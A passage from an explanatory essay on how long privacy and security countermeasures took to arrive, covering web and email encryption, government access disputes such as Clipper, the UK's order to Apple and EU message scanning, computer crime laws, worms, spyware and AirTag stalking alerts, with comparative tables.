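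The two browsers have different users in different countries, and they count slightly different events. Felt, Barnes and colleagues combined data from both browsers with scans of websites in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, the most careful account of such differences. They found that by February 2017 most browsing on desktop computers used HTTPS, but half of the top websites still did not use it by default and most small ones did not support it at all. Both findings can be true because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. If nine people in ten visit one encrypted site and the tenth visits an unencrypted one, 90 per cent of visits are encrypted but only half of the sites are.

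Even the share of page loads that are encrypted depends on browsing habits unrelated to security. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people each search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens every result in a new tab, so she loads Google once and 10 per cent of her page loads are encrypted. The other goes back to Google after each result, so 50 per cent of his page loads are encrypted.

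The share of requests that are encrypted can differ from the share of reading time spent on encrypted pages, because one page can require hundreds of separate downloads for its pictures, advertisements and scripts. The *Washington Post* home page made 262 requests to 41 different sources. If someone divides her time equally between an encrypted page that makes nine requests and an unencrypted page that makes one, 90 per cent of her requests are encrypted but only half of her reading time is.

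In early 2017, people using Chrome on Android still spent more time on unencrypted sites than on encrypted ones. Felt and colleagues suspected this was because users reached Facebook and other large services through apps and opened the browser for smaller sites. Browser statistics do not capture app traffic.

Page loads and time spent are better measures of how well a defence protects people than a count of websites, because they give more weight to the sites people use. But they can still hide a serious exposure. A person who reads encrypted news all day will score highly even if she then sends her medical history through an unencrypted form.

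### Why email users still can't encrypt

Encryption was available for email before it was available for the web. In 1991 the US Senate considered a bill urging makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain readable messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, responded by rushing out a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which gave ordinary computer users strong public-key encryption. But it required users to manage their own keys, which most email users could not do.

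Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested this in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They recruited twelve people who knew how to use email but not public-key encryption, and gave them PGP 5.0, whose modern graphical interface reviewers had praised. Each participant played a political campaign volunteer who had to send a secret plan, signed and encrypted, to the rest of the team. They had 90 minutes and could read the manual.

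Only four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident. Seven encrypted messages with their own public key instead of the recipients', so the recipients could not have opened them, and one never worked out how to encrypt. Twelve people are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but these were fairly capable users who had an hour and a half and no other task. Their errors were similar, and clearer icons would not have helped much, because most participants could use the buttons but did not understand whose key did what.

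Encrypted email remained difficult to use after PGP 5.0. In 2015, Scott Ruoti and colleagues gave ten pairs of participants a more modern encryption tool, and only one pair managed to exchange encrypted email within an hour. Christian Stransky and colleagues (2022) examined records of more than 81 million emails from a German university, covering 27 years, and found that 0.06 per cent were encrypted end to end.

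Email has many competing providers and programs, so no single company can switch everyone to end-to-end encryption. The recipient must first set up encryption, and the sender must then find the recipient's key and confirm that it is genuine. Users also want to search old mail and filter out spam, which is harder for a provider that cannot read the messages. Mail companies did take the easier step of encrypting the connections between their servers. An outsider tapping a cable now gets much less than in 2010, but the companies at either end can still read the mail.

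WhatsApp avoided most of these difficulties because one company controlled the app on every phone. In April 2016 it finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users. The app creates the keys, fetches the recipient's public key from WhatsApp's servers and encrypts the message. The user sees an ordinary chat and can send encrypted messages without knowing it.

In return, users have to trust WhatsApp to hand out the right keys. They can check by comparing a code with the other person, but few do. The encryption also does not hide who talks to whom or stop spyware from reading messages on the device. Still, WhatsApp gave its users default protection against anyone who intercepts their messages, which PGP had not done in 25 years.

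### Counting the defence from 1976, 2000 and 2010

The table gives the lag in calendar years from three dates: the publication of public-key encryption, the year when about half of American adults were online, and the release of Firesheep.

| Protection | Year | From 1976 | From 2000 | From 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail encrypts connections by default | 2010 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| WhatsApp finishes its switch to end-to-end encryption | 2016 | 40 | 16 | 6 |
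| Most desktop browsing uses HTTPS | By early 2017 | 41 | 17 | 7 |
| Chrome asks before opening unencrypted public sites | 2026 | 50 | 26 | 16 |
| Most email has end-to-end encryption | None by 2026 | More than 50 | More than 26 | More than 16 |

Counting from 1976 shows how long the idea took to become a product that people could use without effort, but it exaggerates the delay in protecting them, because hardly anybody sent private messages by computer then. A better start date is 2000 for interception by internet companies and governments, which could read traffic as soon as people produced it, and 2010 for interception by amateurs. Most desktop browsing was protected within about seven years of 2010, a much shorter wait than American telephone users had for Title III after getting telephones at home.

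WhatsApp's billion users were still a minority of the world's internet users in 2016, and many Americans continued to send ordinary text messages, which phone companies can read.

### Clipper, CALEA and the export rules

Governments saw encryption itself as the new capability that needed a countermeasure, and they wanted one that would preserve the access they had always had to letters and telephone calls.

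In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The encryption was strong, but two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's built-in key. At the start of a call, the chip would transmit the key for that conversation, encrypted so that only the built-in key could unlock it. Police with legal authority could identify the chip, collect the two halves of its key and listen. Clipper would be voluntary, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

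Privacy groups, technology companies and most of the public disliked the Clipper plan, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw. The receiving chip checked the police-access data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could keep submitting false data until some passed, and then make an encrypted call that the stored keys would not open. The administration had given up on Clipper by 1996, and no American law has since required companies to store keys for the police.

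The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the 1994 law that makes telephone companies build tappable networks, has lasted much better and is still in force. The FBI had argued that digital switches would otherwise make many taps impossible. But the act does not require a telephone company to decrypt a conversation that its customer has encrypted, unless the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. CALEA therefore never obliged WhatsApp to build in access. Since 2007 the act has also covered broadband providers and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network.

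Export controls, which were older than either measure, were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also discouraged American companies from building it into products they wanted to sell worldwide. Federal investigators spent almost three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the rules when PGP spread abroad, and dropped the case in January 1996. By then, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the rules treated printed pages differently from a disk, and foreign readers could scan the code back into a computer.

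In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that took under three days to break a message encrypted under the US government's standard, which used 56-bit keys. Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that offered stronger products. New US rules in January 2000 let them sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. As of late 2026, some paperwork and the bans on sales to embargoed countries remain, but the controls no longer keep strong encryption from ordinary users.

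### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers deal with companies one at a time and in secret. The Home Secretary can, with a senior judge's approval, give a company a "technical capability notice" that requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. That help can include removing encryption that the company itself applied.

In early 2025 the government used this power on Apple, targeting Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature launched in late 2022 for Apple's iCloud storage service. The feature keeps the keys for most of a customer's stored data, including phone backups and photos, on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data. Apple withdrew the feature from British users that February instead of weakening it, and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases.

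Outsiders struggled to follow what happened next because the government would not admit that the order existed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued another order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the second order applied only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

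On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's three judges confirmed that the notice exists and rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) record that Apple and the government hope to prepare for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November.

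The order has reduced the protection available in Britain before any court has ruled on whether ministers had the power to issue it. Apple's withdrawal also affects every British customer, including the great majority whom the police will never want to investigate.

### The EU's message-scanning proposal

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging and storage companies to search their users' content for child sexual abuse, including in encrypted services. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control".

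A company can find known abuse images in unencrypted messages by comparing a digital fingerprint of each picture with the fingerprints of those images. It cannot do this on its servers when messages are end-to-end encrypted. The usual proposal is client-side scanning, in which the app checks each picture on the user's phone before encrypting it. The encryption still protects the message from interceptors, but the app may report its contents to someone else first.

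EU governments could not agree for more than three years on whether to make companies scan private messages. In late 2025 they dropped compulsory scanning from their common position and chose to let companies scan voluntarily (CADE Project, *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*). The European Parliament wants compulsory searches, but only of people under suspicion. By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). The governments' legal advisers still objected to the general searching of private messages.

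A temporary law had permitted voluntary scanning since 2021, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the two sides failed to extend it. Meister reports that some large companies kept scanning anyway. In July, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union replaced the law with a *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). It allows companies to look for abuse material and for adults trying to groom children, but excludes any message "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps.

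The permanent law remains unsettled in early December 2026. In a November diplomatic cable, at least nine governments supported voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, while the Parliament wanted searches limited to known material and particular suspects, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, has since proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears this would open the way to client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). The next negotiating session is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages continue until April 2028.

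The dates of the main measures show how early governments began, whether the count starts with PGP or with WhatsApp.

| Government measure | Year | Years from PGP (1991) | Years from WhatsApp's default (2016) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | 1993 | 2 | −23 | Abandoned |
| CALEA | 1994 | 3 | −22 | In force, with its exception for customers' own encryption |
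| Investigatory Powers Act | 2016 | 25 | 0 | In force; the tribunal has yet to rule on the order to Apple |
| EU scanning proposal | 2022 | 31 | 6 | Under negotiation |

Governments first responded soon after encryption reached ordinary users, or before it did, but none of these measures lets police in the United States, Britain or the EU read most end-to-end encrypted messages. Governments therefore do not yet have a countermeasure that meets the standard of effective coverage.

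### Lost evidence and built-in weaknesses

Police argue that encryption should not put evidence beyond a judge's reach. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can already authorise access to a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". Private conversations have never been completely immune from lawful search, and Title III is based on the same compromise.

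The amount of evidence that police lose to encryption is harder to measure. In 2017 the FBI said that encryption had kept it out of 7,775 phones in a single year. It admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once, and the *Washington Post* put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000. Police can often get evidence in other ways, such as from cloud backups, location records or the other person's phone. But they may not request a wiretap that they know will produce nothing, and those cases do not appear in any statistics.

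The evidence is stronger for child abuse images, because companies find most of them by scanning and often report suspects unknown to the police. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in its Messenger app in December 2023. Reports to the American clearing house for such material fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new way of grouping related reports, but even with the groups separated, the 2024 total was 29.2 million. Many reports concern copies of the same picture, and the totals don't measure how many children were rescued or suspects convicted. Still, warrants can't replace scanning here, because the police don't know whom to name in them.

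Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern in March 2026, when the temporary scanning law was about to lapse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Her warning was about unencrypted services, so it supports voluntary scanning more than access to encrypted messages.

Security researchers reply that anyone who steals or discovers a way in built for the police can use it too, and they can point to real intrusions. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the lawful interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, thirty years after CALEA, American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.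 US cybersecurity officials then advised people at high risk, such as senior politicians, to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, the kind of encryption that the FBI had long complained about.

In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the short, deliberately weak encryption keys from the US export rules of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using one. The United States had dropped the restriction fifteen years earlier, but engineers had never removed all of the code.

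Two GCHQ officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, suggested a narrower method in 2018. A messaging company would secretly add a police officer to a suspect's chat, much as it adds a member to a group, without changing the encryption. This would avoid creating a master key that could open everyone's messages. However, the company would have to design its app to deceive users about who is in the conversation, and a hostile government or a corrupt employee could use the same function.

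Client-side scanning does not need a stored key, but whoever controls the list of forbidden pictures could add others, and even a small error rate across billions of messages would produce a great many false accusations. In an open letter, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, publicised the letter on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. But legislators have also accepted part of the security argument. In the preamble to the July 2026 law, they warn that malicious outsiders could abuse "any weakening of encryption".

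The security argument is strongest against general access, where a stolen key or compromised system exposes people who are not suspected of anything. It is weaker against searching a named suspect's phone under a warrant, which can be done without changing the software on everyone else's phones. Such searches take more police time and money per person, and they do not find offenders the police don't already know about.

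## How long did defences against hacking, spyware and hidden trackers take?

Encryption protects a message in transit, but an intruder who breaks into the phone or computer at either end can read whatever its owner can. Most break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a software flaw that an intruder could use. Engineers have often fixed such flaws within days of learning about an attack, but getting the fixes onto most people's devices has taken years. Laws against intruders have had mixed results.

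### From phone phreaks to computer crime laws

In the mid-1960s, American hobbyists called "phreaks" worked out how to manipulate the telephone network to make free calls. Gwern's estimate of 30 years for hacking starts from then. But prosecutors could already charge phreaks with fraud for making calls without paying. The best-known phreak, John Draper, received five years' probation in 1972.

Older laws dealt less well with computers. Copying a file leaves the owner still holding it, so it is hard to call this theft, and an intruder who connects by telephone has not trespassed on anyone's land. *Computer Crime* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares the different kinds of computer abuse to embezzlement, vandalism and joyriding. This variety made it hard to write one law for all of them.

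Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced the first major federal computer-crime bill in 1977. Government auditors had just found 69 computer-related crimes affecting federal programmes, with losses of over $2 million. Congress did not pass the bill, partly because members thought it intruded too far on state matters. Florida passed the first state law in 1978, and Kalat recalls in *Nervous System* that people soon held it up as a model for the rest of the country.

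Congress moved faster after President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?*, Reagan asked the country's top general whether this could happen, and a week later the general told him it could. Six anti-hacking bills were before Congress by the end of the year. Newspapers were also reporting that teenagers had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

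The first federal act, dated 12 October 1984 in EBSCO's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 (CFAA)*, protected only classified information, the files of financial institutions and the federal government's own computers. Congress had removed two clauses that would have protected other businesses. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Reagan signed in October 1986, added offences of fraud and damage and covered some crimes that involved computers in different states. According to NACDL's *CFAA Background*, Congress dropped the limited category of "federal interest" computers in 1996. The act now applies to any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically everything connected to the internet.

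By late 1985, most Americans lived in a state with some kind of computer crime law. *Computer Crime* counts 45 such states, though three of those had only added data or computer services to their definition of property. The five states without a law, of which New York was by far the largest, held about 12 per cent of Americans.

Counting from phreaks' attacks on telephone networks in the mid-1960s, Florida took about 13 years to pass a computer crime law and Congress took nearly 20. But few people could reach a stranger's computer until cheap modems let home computers connect by telephone. The Hayes Smartmodem, a popular model, went on sale in 1981. Congress passed the first federal act three years later, and by 1985 most Americans were covered by a state law.

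Even with laws in place, the authorities brought few cases against hackers until Operation Sundevil, a set of Secret Service raids in 1990, according to an account quoted in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*. The laws may also have been aimed at the wrong people. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the press had exaggerated the threat from teenagers, who mostly did little damage and could often have been stopped by better passwords. Dishonest employees with permission to use the computer were a far greater risk. The federal act still deals poorly with them. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database.

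The act also discouraged another countermeasure, security research, because it was broad enough to frighten researchers who look for flaws in order to report them. It took until 2022, 36 years after the act passed, for the Justice Department to tell prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

Britain made hacking a crime in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, after a prosecution under existing law failed. In the mid-1980s two computer journalists, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold, got into British Telecom's Prestel information service and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that typing someone else's password created a false document. The House of Lords rejected this argument in 1988 and left Parliament to decide whether to create a new crime.

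### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. It copied itself so many times that infected machines slowed down or stopped, but it did not delete files.

GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the response to the worm. The first reports came at nine on a Wednesday evening, and by early morning the worm was in thousands of computers. Programmers had posted a patch (a software repair) for one of the two flaws by Thursday morning, and the University of California, Berkeley, posted patches for both by late that night. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening.

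The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, was a guess. Somebody at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines there, and others applied that percentage to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought the number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

The quick recovery depended on experts at a few universities. More than a month later, several manufacturers had still not supplied patches to their customers. According to GAO, one company sold so many versions of its system that each repair required about 12 different patches, all of which had to be tested for new flaws. The company did not know who all its customers were, and it said that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Manufacturers that waited for the next regular release could leave a known flaw open for six to nine months.

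Publishing a patch also shows intruders where the flaw is. Defenders then have to install the patch before intruders use the flaw, which has become harder now that AI can find flaws too. In October 1988 Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a different program. Over the next two months intruders used that flaw to enter the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one manufacturer's version of the patch was not yet available, and the Mitre Corporation, whose staff had patched many computers but missed one.

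People who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and some disconnected their computers from the internet, which also cut them off from news about repairs. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports and circulate fixes. Many governments and companies later founded similar teams.

No federal statute mentioned worms or viruses, and GAO warned that the 1986 act was untested in such cases and left important terms undefined. A jury nevertheless convicted Morris under the act's general wording in January 1990. He received probation, community service and a $10,050 fine.

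### Automatic updates

Antivirus programs arrived almost as fast as the emergency teams. The first virus for IBM-compatible personal computers appeared in 1986, and companies were selling software against such viruses by 1987. But owners had to buy the programs and keep their lists of known viruses up to date. Microsoft did not build full antivirus protection into Windows until Windows 8 in 2012.

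Patches had the same weakness, because somebody had to install them. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. That August the Blaster worm infected at least hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, less than four weeks after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

Microsoft responded in August 2004 with a large free update to Windows XP. It turned on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from outside, and showed owners a screen urging them to let Windows install future patches automatically. Windows 10, released in 2015, installed patches on home computers by default, without asking.

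Many organisations still delay updates, sometimes with good reason, since a patch can break other software they depend on. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments, two months after Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw it exploited.

### Telling people about break-ins

A patch does not help people whose records an intruder has already copied, and for a long time no general law required companies to notify them. TRW, a credit agency with files on about 90 million Americans, had no such duty in 1984, when newspapers reported that a password for the agency had been circulating among hackers.

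California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, after an intruder reached the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. Since July 2003, organisations have had to notify Californians if an unauthorised person has probably obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. Because the law exempts encrypted data, it gave companies a reason to encrypt.

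A second scandal then led other states to adopt similar laws. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as California law required, and contacted some 110,000 people elsewhere only after an outcry. Other legislatures saw that their own residents had no right to a warning. By 2006 states with more than half of the population had similar laws in force. South Dakota and Alabama were the last to pass one, in 2018.

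Laws like California's took three years to spread from one state to cover most Americans, and another twelve to reach all fifty states. State recognition of the right to privacy took more than thirty years to reach half the population. Legislators could copy California's text, whereas courts could recognise the privacy torts only when a suitable lawsuit arose in their state.

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted breach-notification laws and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by only about 6 per cent. Notification letters arrive after the data has been stolen, and many recipients do nothing about them.

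### Pegasus

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found that the link in the messages would have installed Pegasus, a program that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus can copy a phone's contents and turn the phone into a listening device. The researchers told Apple on 15 August, and Apple released a patch ten days later.

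The patch closed the flaws used in the attack on Mansoor, but NSO found others. In 2019 its spyware targeted about 1,400 people through WhatsApp, which fixed its app and sued NSO.

Governments acted only after a much larger scandal. In July 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had spied on journalists and activists in many countries. OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021) reported that the US Commerce Department put NSO and three other companies on its trade blacklist that November. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022) explains that the listing blocks exports of American hardware and software to NSO. The listing does not stop NSO from selling Pegasus to foreign governments.

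Apple added Lockdown Mode to the iPhone in September 2022. It blocks most kinds of message attachment and turns off other features that spyware makers have exploited. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode had warned some users of an attempted Pegasus attack. But users have to know about it, turn it on and put up with a less convenient phone, so it suits people who already suspect that a government is targeting them.

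In 2023 President Joe Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a serious security risk or that foreign governments might misuse. In 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on people connected with Intellexa, which makes the rival spyware Predator. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a code of practice from the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France had organised. The code calls for oversight of how states buy and use these tools, but it is voluntary.

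NSO has consistently replied that its products prevent terrorism and crime. But its customers choose the targets in secret, and some treat journalists as suspects.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 a California jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found this excessive and cut it to $4 million. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that she also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The ban probably mattered more to those users than the damages, but NSO appealed the ban.

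WhatsApp has struggled to enforce the ban. In June 2026 its owner, Meta, accused NSO of violating it by trying to lure users to malicious websites (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*). A Meta investigator had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts to NSO but would not explain in detail how, because this would help spyware makers avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" without such details (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Companies may therefore have to weaken their technical defences to win in court.

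Individual victims have had less success in court. On 30 September 2026 a federal court dismissed a suit by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose staff were targeted with Pegasus. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* said the journalists would appeal.

The American government has undone some of its earlier measures. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. In a letter published by Senator Bennet's office (2026), senators complained that the Treasury had given their committee no explanation. Two months after the Treasury's decision, a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with abuses of Predator, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026).

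Michigan Public also reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) revived a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in August 2025, after the Biden administration had suspended it. The contract has since ended, but in April 2026 ICE's acting director confirmed that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He did not name the product. ICE says it follows the Constitution and Biden's order, but civil liberties lawyers cannot tell whether its agents get warrants first.

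NSO was still on the US trade blacklist in June 2026, though it has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020 and appointed a former Trump ambassador as its chairman. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in spring 2026 that about 100 countries had spyware or similar tools that could target British devices. Spyware has therefore kept spreading while the United States, its most important opponent, has become less strict.

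### AirTags

Apple began selling the AirTag, a coin-sized tracker for keys and luggage, on 30 April 2021. It sends out a Bluetooth signal, and any iPhone that passes nearby reports its own location to Apple's servers, where the tracker's owner can look it up. Close to a billion iPhones take part, so the AirTag can be located in most places people go, even though it has no satellite receiver. The owner can also use it to track another person by hiding it in their bag.

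Apple launched the AirTag with two protections against stalking. An iPhone would warn its user if an unknown AirTag was travelling with her, and an AirTag away from its owner would eventually chirp. When a *Washington Post* columnist had a colleague track him around San Francisco, the AirTag chirped only after three days, according to iMore's *Review sees if Apple's AirTag prevents stalking with mixed results*. On 3 June, five weeks after the launch, Apple shortened the wait to between 8 and 24 hours.

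Owners of Android phones got much less protection. Apple released an app for them in December 2021, but they had to suspect a tracker and start a scan themselves. Researchers in Germany built an alternative, AirGuard, that scanned automatically. *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) reports that AirGuard had over 200,000 active installations and raised about 1,400 alarms a day. In July 2023, Android phones began to warn users about AirTags without a special app (MacRumors, 2023). In May 2024, Apple and Google introduced alerts on iPhones and Android phones for trackers from any maker that follows their common standard.

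Apple responded quickly to misuse of its trackers, mainly because it controlled the tracker, the network and the iPhone, and could change all three with software updates. Critics could also make their case easily, because the misuse was simple to understand and any journalist could test the protections for $29. Lawsuits and reports of murders added pressure. Extending the protections to Android phones took more than two years because Apple needed Google's cooperation.

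The delay is longer if we count from 2012, when Tile began selling Bluetooth trackers. Tile did not give potential victims a way to scan for its trackers until 2022. Heinrich and colleagues call the manufacturers' reaction to stalking "delayed", which is fair in Tile's case. But a Tile tracker relied on passers-by who had installed Tile's app, so it was less useful to a stalker than an AirTag.

State legislatures acted after the companies did. Florida made secretly tracking someone a felony from October 2024, and a new Ohio offence took effect in 2025. Texas already prohibited putting a tracker on a car without the owner's consent, and France already had a law punishing location tracking without consent with up to a year in prison.

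### Do the alerts work?

Alerts about unknown trackers work much better on iPhones than on Android phones. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) describes an experiment in which 50 people carried a stranger's AirTag, 25 with iPhones and 25 with Android phones. Every iPhone tested delivered a warning, but only 14 of the Android users received one. These were good conditions, since all the phones supported the alerts and had the right settings turned on.

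About 70 per cent of smartphones worldwide run Android. If the results held everywhere, roughly 69 per cent of smartphone users would get a warning (all of the 30 per cent with iPhones, plus 56 per cent of the 70 per cent with Android). But the results included only 25 Android users, so the true Android rate could easily be anywhere from about 37 to 73 per cent.

The warning may also come too late. *Track You* (Shafqat, Gerzon and colleagues, 2023) studied the iPhone alerts, which took between 30 minutes and nine hours to appear, according to Northeastern University's *Apple AirTags can track lost suitcase, but slow to alert for stalking*. Phones often wait until the user gets home, to avoid false alarms about trackers belonging to fellow passengers on a train, but by then the stalker knows where the user lives. A shorter wait would produce more false alarms, which lead people to ignore real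 ones.

Some people already ignore tracker warnings. In a second experiment, 19 participants unknowingly carried a disguised AirTag in what they were told was a study of physical activity. Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues report in *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection* that many disregarded the warning entirely. One thought switching off the phone would help, but the tracker would have kept working. The warning stated that the item's owner could see its location, but it did not mention stalking.

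None of these studies measured whether stalking has become less common. Heinrich and colleagues surveyed 5,253 people, of whom about 8 per cent had been victims of location tracking, but there is no comparable survey from before the alerts. AirGuard's alarms can't be used to measure the change either, because an unknown share of them are false.

### First response and effective coverage

The table counts each lag from when the capability became a practical danger to ordinary people or organisations.

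| Capability and start date | First response | Lag | Effective coverage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers by telephone (cheap modems, 1981) | Florida's computer crime law, 1978 | −3 years | State laws cover most Americans by 1985 | At most 4 years |
| Worms (Morris, November 1988) | First patch, the next morning | Less than a day | Windows XP firewall and update prompts, 2004 at the earliest | About 16 years |
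| Copying personal records (TRW, 1984) | California's notification law, 2003 | 19 years | Similar laws cover most Americans by 2006 | At most 22 years |
| Commercial spyware (messages to Mansoor, August 2016) | Apple's patch | 15 days | None by late 2026 | More than 10 years |
| Hidden trackers (AirTag, April 2021) | iPhone alerts, at launch | None | Automatic alerts on Android, July 2023 | 2 years and 3 months |

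The computer crime figures understate how long the law took to provide a working defence, because they count statutes that authorities rarely enforced before 1990. The tracker figures become 9 and 11 years if the count starts with Tile.

The first responses to worms and spyware came within days because a few engineers could write a patch without anyone's permission. Protecting most people against worms took 16 years because it required changing almost every home computer, and Microsoft had to stop relying on owners to install its patches. Automatic updates have since removed much of that delay for phones, but they do not solve the problem of spyware, because its makers move on to unpatched flaws.

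## Why did some countermeasures take months and others generations?

The table compares the main cases. Where the start date is debatable, it gives the earliest and latest candidates, such as 1895 (the first known police wiretaps) and 1946 (telephones in half of American homes). A blank means no significant countermeasure of that kind had arrived by late 2026.

| Capability | Start date | First legal response | Effective legal coverage | First technical defence | Default protection | Main social response |
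|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable cameras | 1888–1900 | 1899, California | 1940–1964, US privacy torts | | | Bans at resorts, scorn for "Kodak fiends" |
| Telephone tapping | 1895–1946 | 1895, Illinois | 1968, US | | | Outcry every ten to fifteen years |
| Computerised files | Late 1960s–2000 | 1970, Hesse | 1998, EU | | | Campaigns against central databases |
| Computer intrusion | 1981–1988 | 1978, Florida | 1985, US states | 1987, antivirus programs | 2004 at the earliest, Windows | Alarm about teenage hackers |
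| Interception of internet traffic | 2000–2010 | 1986, US | | 1991, PGP | Early 2017, most desktop browsing | Demand for encryption after the 2013 leaks |
| Camera phones | 2000–2004 | 2004, South Korea and US | 2019, England | By 2004, shutter sound | 2004, South Korea | Phones put away in changing rooms |
| Face recognition | 2010–2020 | 2008, Illinois | | | | Alarm over Clearview |
| Commercial spyware | 2016 | 2021, US trade blacklist | | 2016, Apple's patch | | Press investigations |
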